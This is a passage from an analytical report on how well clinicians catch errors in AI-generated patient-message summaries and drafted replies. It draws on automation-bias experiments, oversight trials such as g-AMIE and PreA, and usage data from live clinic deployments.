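A single catch rate doesn't show which kinds of error clinicians miss. Suppose half of the 50 errors are omissions, and the clinicians catch 10% of the omissions but 70% of the other errors. The overall catch rate is still 40%, but three-quarters of the errors they miss are omissions. If researchers tested these clinicians only on wrong drugs and wrong doses, they would report a catch rate of 70%, and the clinic would be much too confident in their review.

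The error rate is also hard to measure. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. AI models did most of the checking. Changing only the checker's instructions moved the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. With the instructions held fixed, one family of models flagged 54.8% of the sampled notes and another flagged 27.8%. In the illustration, doubling the error rate by changing the checker would raise the errors left from 30 to 60, even though the summaries and the clinicians would be the same.

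A reviewer can also make a correct summary wrong, for instance by changing "diabetes and neuropathy" to "diabetic neuropathy". If clinicians introduced errors into just over 2% of the 950 good summaries among the 1,000, the 20 new errors would cancel out their 20 catches. Leaving good text alone matters more as models improve, because if only 1% of the summaries were wrong, spoiling 0.4% of the good ones would cancel out the catches at the same catch rate.

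Review also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 summaries take more than eight hours to review, or 25 minutes for every error caught. If the error rate is 1%, each error caught takes more than two hours. A clinic has to decide whether this is the best use of a clinician's time, and the clinician has to stay alert through long runs of error-free summaries. Most experiments so far measure only one or two of these three things.

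### Why reviewers miss omissions

"Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of a cough?" is a dangerous summary of the pregnant patient's message, but it would be a good summary of the same message from a 60-year-old man. A reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell which patient wrote the message, however expert or careful the reviewer is. They could send back every lisinopril summary that doesn't mention pregnancy, but nearly all of those would be fine.

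A reviewer who sees the patient's message next to the summary can detect an omission, but to do so they have to take each detail in the message, decide whether it matters, and look for it in the summary. This is less natural than checking each statement in the summary against the message, and it requires reading the whole message closely, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Errors of omission are a similar problem in AI-drafted replies. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which describes software for checking such drafts, calls them notoriously hard to address. To find one, a busy clinician has to not only answer the message but also apply a separate checklist without being prompted.

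The closest experimental parallel comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI, although they could see the whole mammogram both times. The missing prompt apparently made them less likely to find cancers they could otherwise have seen.

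The study was small, and its designers deliberately included more AI errors than clinicians would see in practice. But it gives reason to doubt that displaying the patient's message beside the summary would be a sufficient safeguard. A clinician who first reads a summarized question about a cough may well skim the patient's message for mentions of the cough.

### Editing drafted replies

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, ran an experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023. GPT-4 wrote 100 hypothetical cases, each with a question from a cancer patient, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered the messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until the replies were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases at each stage, so 56 of the cases were each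 seen by two doctors and the other 44 by one.

The doctors also rated the unedited drafts. In 11 of the 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctor judged that the draft risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it risked death. TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* and other accounts mistakenly give the 7.1% as a share of the drafts rather than of the ratings. Since many drafts had two ratings, the 11 ratings could cover between 6 and 11 of the 100 drafts.

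Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the situation was, rather than getting the medical content wrong. The calm answer to the summary that left out the pregnancy would be the same kind of error.

The experiment doesn't demonstrate that review works. The doctors noticed dangerous drafts, but they were also the ones who rated the danger. If a doctor overlooked a danger, the draft was recorded as safe, so there is no independent list of errors from which to calculate a catch rate. Chen and colleagues also report the risk of harm only before editing, not after.

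Chen and colleagues measured how closely the edited replies resembled the AI drafts. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians then recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained, such as education, self-care advice, or an instruction to come in urgently. The researchers found no detectable difference in content between the drafts and the edited replies (P = 0.81), but a clear difference between the edited replies and the doctors' own (P < 0.0001).

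GPT-4's drafts contained more education and more advice on what to do if things got worse than the doctors' own replies did, but they were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise. This difference matters for safety because, if the edited replies kept the drafts' mix of content, some patients would have received an explanation when the same doctor, writing unaided, would have told them to come in.

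The doctors also agreed with each other more when they had drafts. The average kappa for content was 0.10, barely above chance, for replies they wrote themselves and 0.52 for drafts they edited. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. That is plausible, but two people who lightly edit the same text will produce similar replies even if the text has not changed their minds. The doctors may also have kept the extra material because it was good and they would not have had time to type it themselves. According to TechTarget, they judged that 82.1% of the drafts were safe and 58% needed no editing.

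The experiment shows that a draft strongly affects the reply and can make it better or worse. A draft based on a faulty summary would presumably affect it too.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared reviewing with writing. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a GPT-4o draft, or by telling the model how to change its draft. Other doctors from the group rated the answers without knowing how each had been produced.

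| | From scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that doctors changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers that began as AI drafts received fewer harmful ratings than answers that doctors wrote themselves, so a doctor's unaided reply is not necessarily the safer option. One hurried doctor, asked whether a patient needed complete rest after an operation, wrote only that bed rest wasn't recommended and the patient could resume daily activities, without mentioning anything to avoid.

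The result provides little evidence about review, though, because nobody rated the drafts as they stood before editing. The doctors left more than three-quarters of the directly edited drafts unchanged, so the result may be mostly due to GPT-4o. Based on the published averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. The drafts were around 60 words long, so the doctors had time to read each one once and do little else.

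The doctors caught some plain errors. The model had answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor corrected this to yes, and another told the model to remove the sentence. But when a draft told patients that they could take a head bath after one week, a doctor who would have said two weeks let it stand because it was "not completely wrong". This may not have been an error, since surgeons differ on such timings. Doctors would probably let omissions through for the same reason, because a reply that leaves something out is seldom completely wrong.

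Editing by instruction also introduced a new kind of mistake. In five cases the model did not do what the doctor had asked, for example deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The interface highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a study of 21 retina questions by Tailor and colleagues, whose results are broadly consistent with those of Sharma and colleagues. Answers that experts wrote by editing GPT-4's text scored highest for quality, and the experts reported that editing saved time. GPT-4's unedited answers scored about the same on safety as answers the experts wrote themselves.

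In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic's tool averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from newer systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer drafts to take much less effort to edit, but the study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. Better drafts lower the error rate in the formula, but they could also lower the catch rate, because a reviewer who has approved 50 good drafts in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

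### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Several teams have planted errors in diagnostic advice to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

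The last column of the table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many of the 40 ratings would be wrong after the radiologist's review. If the radiologist had accepted every suggestion, 12 would be wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Wrong ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
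| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

If the third column is taken as a catch rate, even the very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones caught a fifth. All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions (second column), which cancelled out most or all of the benefit of catching wrong ones. Only the very experienced group ended up with fewer wrong ratings than the "AI" alone, and the difference was small.

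These numbers shouldn't be used directly in the formula for question summaries. The boundaries between BI-RADS categories aren't sharp, so many of the rejected suggestions were probably close calls, and changing a word in a summary seldom makes it wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study also doesn't show how often the radiologists would have been right without one. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient depended on the readings, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. For example, radiologists who kept seeing odd suggestions might have become suspicious, which would make the catch rate too high for a system that is seldom wrong.

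*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to protect against false alarms, though the sample was small. The mammography results are less encouraging, and question summaries have no obvious specialist readers.

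*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

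| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The averages in the last column understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of those cases came with good advice. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases with good advice, and all the cases were equally hard, they reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That rate is fairly good, but it is a generous estimate of how often physicians catch wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, so the rest could not have been misled by it, whereas a clinician who works from a question summary has to read it.

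As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped. But 20 hours of training didn't solve the problem, and few clinics will offer their staff that much.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a Columbia University study which found that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. The effect was especially strong when a language model's explanation came first. This is a reason to have clinicians read a patient's message before its summary. However, a summary saves little time when it is read second, so clinics would be under pressure to reverse the order.

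Showing clinicians the model's reasoning has not helped much. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases alone, then with the model's answer, then with its reasoning as well. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not undo this. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to almost 6,000, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

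Deference to AI also grows as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. This suggests that reviewers may be especially likely to accept summaries with omissions, which are among the hardest errors to check for. The same review describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice.

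Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Clinics that replaced the model with a human summariser would therefore still need reviewers who check the summaries.

Review can also work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez also covers, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. An AI mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist a specific place to check, which can take seconds. An added or altered fact in a question summary could be as easy to check if the software highlighted the matching words in the patient's message, but a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to attach a highlight to.

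### When the doctor can ask the patient

The largest study with evidence against automation bias is a trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with staff help, or not use it. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. PreA talked with each patient for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report just before the consultation.

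Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were copying from the chatbot by comparing their clinical notes for PreA patients with their notes for other patients, which should differ if they were. A classifier distinguished the two sets about as well as guessing would, with an F1 score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). The team also compared the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment separately, and found no significant difference in any. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

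The PreA trial is good evidence against wholesale copying. Chen and colleagues' edited replies were easy to distinguish from the doctors' own, but the PreA trial found no similar difference, even though its doctors were seeing real patients under time pressure. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes in the PreA-only group and 4.4 minutes without PreA, so the doctors had a strong reason to take shortcuts.

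But the test is not sensitive enough to detect missed errors. Suppose that 5% of PreA's reports contained an important mistake and the specialists carried 60% of those mistakes into their notes. Only 3% of the notes would be affected, and the two sets would look alike. The sets would also look alike if the specialists adopted every diagnosis PreA suggested, as long as those diagnoses were usually the ones they would have reached anyway.

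The team also compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, on the history in 65.8% and on the tests in 70.7%. They disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7%, and in the rest the doctor's note didn't address the item. Such close agreement could mean that PreA was accurate, that the specialists deferred to it, or both. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so it presumably had some influence on them.

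The doctors spent about 15 seconds on each report before meeting the patient. If a report omitted a pregnancy, the doctor could still have asked about it in the next three minutes, or the patient or a relative in the room could have mentioned it. A clinician who answers a portal message from a summary has no such chance to catch the omission unless they write back to ask. The PreA result is therefore much more encouraging for summaries that a doctor reads before a conversation than for summaries that replace one.

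### Summaries with links to their sources

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested a different way to help doctors check summaries. The system summarises the past notes of patients with heart failure and lists the source notes at the end, so that a doctor can look up where a statement came from. In a pilot, eight physicians each answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using only the full record for some patients and both the record and the summary for others.

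| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Average time | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

Neither difference was statistically significant. With a summary available, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, and those answers were about as accurate as the ones they took from the record (88.0% versus 86.4%). Physicians who used the summary more also finished faster. The physicians liked the references, though some wanted to see a source by hovering over a statement instead of scrolling to the end.

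On this evidence, the summaries were good enough to rely on, but it is less clear that the references made them so. Verma and colleagues did not plant errors or test the same summaries without references, so the pilot does not measure what share of errors reviewers catch in summaries with or without linked references.

The 19 questions also made reviewing easier by giving the physicians a checklist. If a question asked about a patient's usual weight and the summary did not mention it, the physician knew that something was missing and could check the record. Physicians relied least on the summary for questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril, and answered only 27.6% of those from the summary alone.

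A clinician reviewing a summary of a patient's question has no list of questions to compare it with. References can't supply one, because each reference links a statement in the summary to its source, and if the summary omits a pregnancy, there is no statement to link. Links from the patient's message to the summary would help more. Software could mark every part of the message that the summary leaves out, and the clinician could skim the marked parts. In most messages the software would mark nearly everything, since the summary is so short, but a word such as "pregnant" might still stand out.

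### Physicians who oversee an AI interview

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested physician review after an AI has questioned the patient and before any advice goes out. Google's g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note, with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician sees the full transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

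The trial used actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant conducted separate interviews under the same rules. Twenty experienced physicians oversaw the work without knowing who had conducted each interview. Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing, so this is one of the few studies to measure how reviewers' changes improved or worsened the notes.

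The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 20. Edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and 10 of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The pattern was weaker for treatment plans, and the edits did not clearly improve the accuracy or readability of the notes.

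Part of the explanation may be that g-AMIE did this task better than its reviewers expected, and well enough that they could not improve on its work. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone also outperformed physicians. It scored 92% on difficult cases, while physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone outperforms people, adding a person to double-check it lowers performance.

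The 4 improvements could still matter more than the 13 setbacks, because diagnostic quality isn't the same as safety. Some edits were mostly cosmetic, such as cutting g-AMIE's justification for its diagnoses to shorten the note. A rater might mark a note down for that even if no patient would be worse off. Other edits were the kind a safety review should produce. Reviewers often removed invented details, and they often added advice to escalate the patient's care. A reviewer can add missing advice like this when they have the whole conversation and enough training to see what should follow from it.

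The independent raters approved of the overseeing physician's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and mostly faulted how the physician had edited the notes. Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study, so a physician who oversees such a system can handle less than twice as many patients.

Vedadi and colleagues also measured how thorough the interviews were. Each scenario had ten warning signs that a careful interviewer should cover. g-AMIE covered 64% of them, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants 52%, and the early-career physicians 40%. The transcript includes everything the patient said, but not what the patient would have said if asked about the other warning signs. The overseeing physician would have to notice the gap and ask for a follow-up instead of sending the message. The overseeing physicians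 declined to send g-AMIE's message in just 4 of the 60 scenarios.

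## Observations of AI-drafted replies in working clinics

Clinicians in a working clinic can ignore the AI's draft, whereas researchers in a controlled trial decide what a reviewer has to read. In the main live studies, clinicians used only about 12% to 20% of drafts, though use rose at one hospital after it added nurses and more training. Low use keeps many bad drafts away from patients. But none of these studies lists which drafts contained errors, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them.

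### How a draft reaches the clinician

The pressure to automate replies is growing. US patients sent their providers 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Most hospitals that have tried AI drafts in practice use Epic's record software, often with GPT-4.

Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, describe how GPT-4 drafts replies to patients' messages at UW Health in Wisconsin. The software sorts each message into general, test results, medication or paperwork. It then gives GPT-4 the message, the latest clinical note and details from the record, such as the patient's age, allergies and medicines. The clinician sees the message and the draft together, and either edits the draft or writes a new reply.

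Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, report that physicians at UC San Diego choose between two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". On one day in January 2024, drafts there took an average of 55 seconds to appear. If a draft takes more than four minutes, the physician gets the message without one.

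In this arrangement, the clinician can still see the patient's own words and check them for details the draft missed. A clinician who saw only a summary of the question couldn't do this, so the live studies probably make review look safer than it would be in a clinic that showed only summaries.

### How many drafts clinicians use

UCHealth in Colorado gave GPT-4 drafts to nurses, medical assistants, physicians and other clinicians in nine clinics between September 2023 and March 2024. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that they used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean use rate of 20% at Stanford. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare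 settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 messages, in which clinicians started with the draft 19.4% of the time when they had one.

These percentages are not strictly comparable because the Colorado team measured use as a share of all drafts, while the Stanford team measured it as a share of the replies clinicians sent. An unused draft reply to a thank-you note that needs no answer lowers the Colorado figure but not the Stanford one.

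In Wisconsin, 27 physicians used 1,327 of 7,605 drafts (17.5%) between April and December 2023. They sent only 202 drafts (2.6%) with little or no editing. The table shows what happened to the rest. The third row is calculated from the published figures on the assumption that the physicians had used every draft that resembled the reply they sent.

| What the physician did | Drafts | Share of the drafts used |
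|---|---|---|
| Sent it unchanged or nearly so | 202 | 15% |
| Edited it, but kept most of the text | 502 | 38% |
| Used it, but rewrote it heavily | 623 | 47% |
| Did not use it | 6,278 | – |

Halfway through the study, Afshar and colleagues rewrote GPT-4's instructions. The share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%, which suggests the drafts had improved. But the share that physicians used also fell, from 20.0% to 14.7%. The team suspects physicians had already formed an opinion of the drafts and stuck to it.

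After the main study, the hospital added 17 nurses and gave staff more training, and use rose to 35.8% (920 of 2,573 drafts). The two changes happened together, so their separate effects are unknown. Nurses in Colorado were also more enthusiastic about the drafts than their colleagues. Of the 12 nurses surveyed, 11 said they could reply more quickly and 8 thought the drafts carried minimal risk of incorrect information. Of the 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians, 20 said they could reply more quickly and 12 thought the risk was minimal.

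English and colleagues suggest that physicians may receive the more complex messages, which are harder for a model to answer. In that case, nurses could be right to trust the drafts more. But nurses might also use more drafts because they are less suspicious of them, and a count of drafts used can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Time spent reading and writing

Checking drafts properly should take clinicians time. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 physicians who had volunteered for the pilot to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 physicians who had not volunteered as a comparison. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more reading time and 17.9% longer replies. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

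In the group that got drafts first, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words at an ordinary speed, and one draft printed in the paper has 103. The physicians may have dismissed many drafts at a glance, or read them after starting a reply, when the software counted the time as writing. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the physicians checked the drafts carefully.

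Some of the physicians' edits do look like careful checking. One patient's pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a medicine in stock, and the draft offered to prescribe it while recommending an appointment to discuss the change. The physician kept the pleasantries but told the patient that the dose was fairly high and could cause side effects, and asked what they thought. The draft also included a promise to review the patient's records to see whether more blood tests were needed. The physician reviewed the records before replying and told the patient that no more tests were needed.

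Other studies have found that drafts saved little or no time. NYU Tandon reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, but time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the gain. The clinicians also chose which drafts to use, so they may have used them for the easier messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that reading and writing times at Stanford did not change, although clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion improved. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study that found no drop in after-hours work.

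Total editing time is also a poor measure of how much safety work a clinician does. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time overall because they were so frequent.

### Higher use for routine messages

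The early pattern has held up fairly well. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent.

A system at the Charité hospital in Berlin has had much higher use. It suggests messages to send to kidney transplant patients, who report their blood pressure, weight and other measurements through an app. Fixed rules determine when it suggests a message, and the text comes from templates that staff prepared with the help of language models. A nurse sends, changes or discards each suggestion. The table shows results for 22,157 suggestions made between May 2024 and March 2026, as reported in *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation* (Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026).

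| Type of message | Suggestions | Sent unchanged | Changed and sent | Not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 4,949 | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Reminder of a missing measurement | 14,240 | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Abnormal or critical value | 2,968 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |

The nurses were much more selective about medical messages than about reminders, so they weren't approving everything by reflex. Roller and colleagues read 20 of the edited messages about abnormal values and found that staff had often added details about the patient or mentioned earlier phone calls. Staff had sometimes made the advice more urgent.

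The 79.6% still isn't a catch rate. The system works from a copy of the database made at 4 a.m., so a suggestion can be out of date by the time a nurse reads it. A nurse may also prefer to phone a patient with a worrying blood pressure. Suggestions disappear after five days, and the published figures don't separate these expired suggestions from the ones nurses rejected.

Nurses also sent a larger share of the suggestions over time, from about 55–66% in the first months to around 90% at the end. The team sees this as a sign of growing familiarity and trust, though it could also mean that nurses were reading the suggestions less carefully.

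### The Dartmouth study of editing

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work AI drafts would create for clinicians. They began with 610,000 portal messages from a rural US health system and extracted 146,000 pairs, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply. About 144,000 of the pairs were for training models. The team tested models on 700 messages:

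- 300 real messages, with the replies that clinicians had sent at the time
- 300 real messages, with new replies by nurses who imagined that they had unlimited time
- 100 partly synthetic messages, with new replies by a primary care clinician.

Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that already uses AI to draft replies. According to the paper, however, the hospital did not let the team's models handle live messages, so the editing figures are estimates rather than records of clinicians at work.

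To make the estimates, a small language model took each sentence of the clinician's reply and looked for the same content in the AI's draft. Each sentence it found was a match (M), and each one it didn't find was something the clinician would have to add (A). Any sentences left over in the draft were ones to delete (D). The score is:

$$\text{edit-F1} = \frac{2M}{2M + A + D}$$

The team tested three small models (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) and three larger ones (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS). These are some of the scores on the partly synthetic messages, the only set they used to test the larger models.

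| Source of the draft | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|
| Small models, basic instructions (average) | 0.16 |
| Small models, after extra training (average) | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS, instructions listing what good replies contain | 0.09 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, basic instructions | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions listing what good replies contain | 0.26 |
| A different clinician | 0.24 |

The team reports that adaptation improved performance by 33%, a relative gain from a low starting point. Extra training raised the small models' average by a quarter on the table's messages and from 0.10 to 0.14 on the nurses' replies. For the replies that clinicians had actually sent, the best average was only 0.15.

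Seegmiller and colleagues interpret Gemini's score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing. But a score of 0 means deleting the whole draft and then writing a reply, so the 26% is a saving compared with getting a useless draft, not with starting from a blank page. Gemini's drafts included 43% of the content in the clinician's replies, and only 20% of the drafts' content matched those replies. This is roughly like a 15-sentence draft that shares 3 sentences with the clinician's 7-sentence reply. The clinician would have to delete 12 sentences and write 4, instead of writing 7. Deleting is quick, so the draft might still save time, but we can't tell from the score.

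The last row of the table, perhaps the most useful for judging human review, shows that a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best AI draft, even though both clinicians were experts. Much of the editing in a real clinic must therefore reflect differences of style and judgement rather than errors.

Some edits matter a great deal, though. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. The score would count this edit as about one deletion and one addition, the same as replacing one friendly greeting with another.

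The physician in this case noticed that a fact was missing and asked for it, rather than correcting a false statement. A clinician might fix a question summary that omits a patient's pregnancy in the same way. Models seldom asked for missing facts without extra training. Only 2% of their drafts asked about symptoms, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies, and the training raised the models' figure to 29%.

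The 36% figure overstates how often clinicians ask questions in practice, however, because many of those replies came from people filling in a form with a separate box for questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in only about 5% of the replies they sent in real time, and about medicines in 2%. They may have phoned some patients instead, but a safeguard that depends on a busy clinician asking the right question seems unreliable.

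### Errors in drafts that seem ready to send

In the radiation oncology comparison by Cao and colleagues, the six clinicians judged that about 70% of the replies from the two newer systems needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the questions got harder, while the newer systems' drafts stayed almost as complete.

Yet the newer drafts still contained mistakes. One told a patient to fast unnecessarily before a PSA test, a blood test used to monitor prostate cancer. Another mentioned medication that was not in the patient's chart. In a third case, all three systems inappropriately recommended that a patient have a PSA test every six months. They made this error despite differing in their instructions and in how they retrieved information from the record, so a clinic can't assume that a second model would catch the first one's error.

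These examples don't give an error rate, because they come from optional comments and the team did not check every reply for errors. The clinicians also agreed less about correctness (an average weighted kappa of 0.25) than about completeness (0.58) or empathy (0.61), although correctness is the most important quality to judge in a safety review.

### Why use and editing don't measure review

A clinician may discard a draft because it is wrong, but also because it is too long, they would rather phone, or they never read it. Sometimes the discarded draft may be the safer one. A patient in Colorado described a thin, yellowish liquid trickling steadily from one nostril. GPT-4's draft mentioned sinus infection and allergies, but also a possible leak of the fluid around the brain, and advised an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues judged this not clinically relevant for the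 clinic concerned. They may be right, since the fluid in such leaks is usually clear, but a steady drip from one nostril is a recognised warning sign.

Low use of drafts also keeps unnoticed errors from reaching patients. If 50 of 1,000 drafts were wrong and clinicians chose 200 drafts at random to work from, they would use about 10 of the wrong ones. The other 40 would never reach a patient, the same result as a review that caught 80% of wrong drafts, even though no one had judged any of them. If use rose to 36%, clinicians would start from about 18 wrong drafts. Clinics that encourage staff to use more drafts therefore lose some of this protection and need better drafts or better checking to make up for it. Even an unused draft may influence a clinician who has read it.

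The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The Wisconsin team called a reply nearly identical to the draft if the two were at least 97.5% the same, character by character. If their measure divides the number of changed characters by the length of the longer text, a reply that added "Are you pregnant?" to an 800-character draft would still count as nearly identical, while removing three paragraphs of harmless advice would count as a major change.

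A clinician who sends a draft unchanged has not necessarily missed an error. Most of the appointment reminders in Berlin presumably needed no changes. To measure a catch rate in a working clinic, independent clinicians would have to compare the patient's message with the draft, list the draft's errors, and check which ones remained in the reply sent to the patient. If the system also used a question summary, they would need to check that against the message too.

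### Rules that rely on review

Some rules treat clinician review as a safeguard in itself. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health, but not about administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. These messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for contacting a human. As enacted, the law waives both requirements if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

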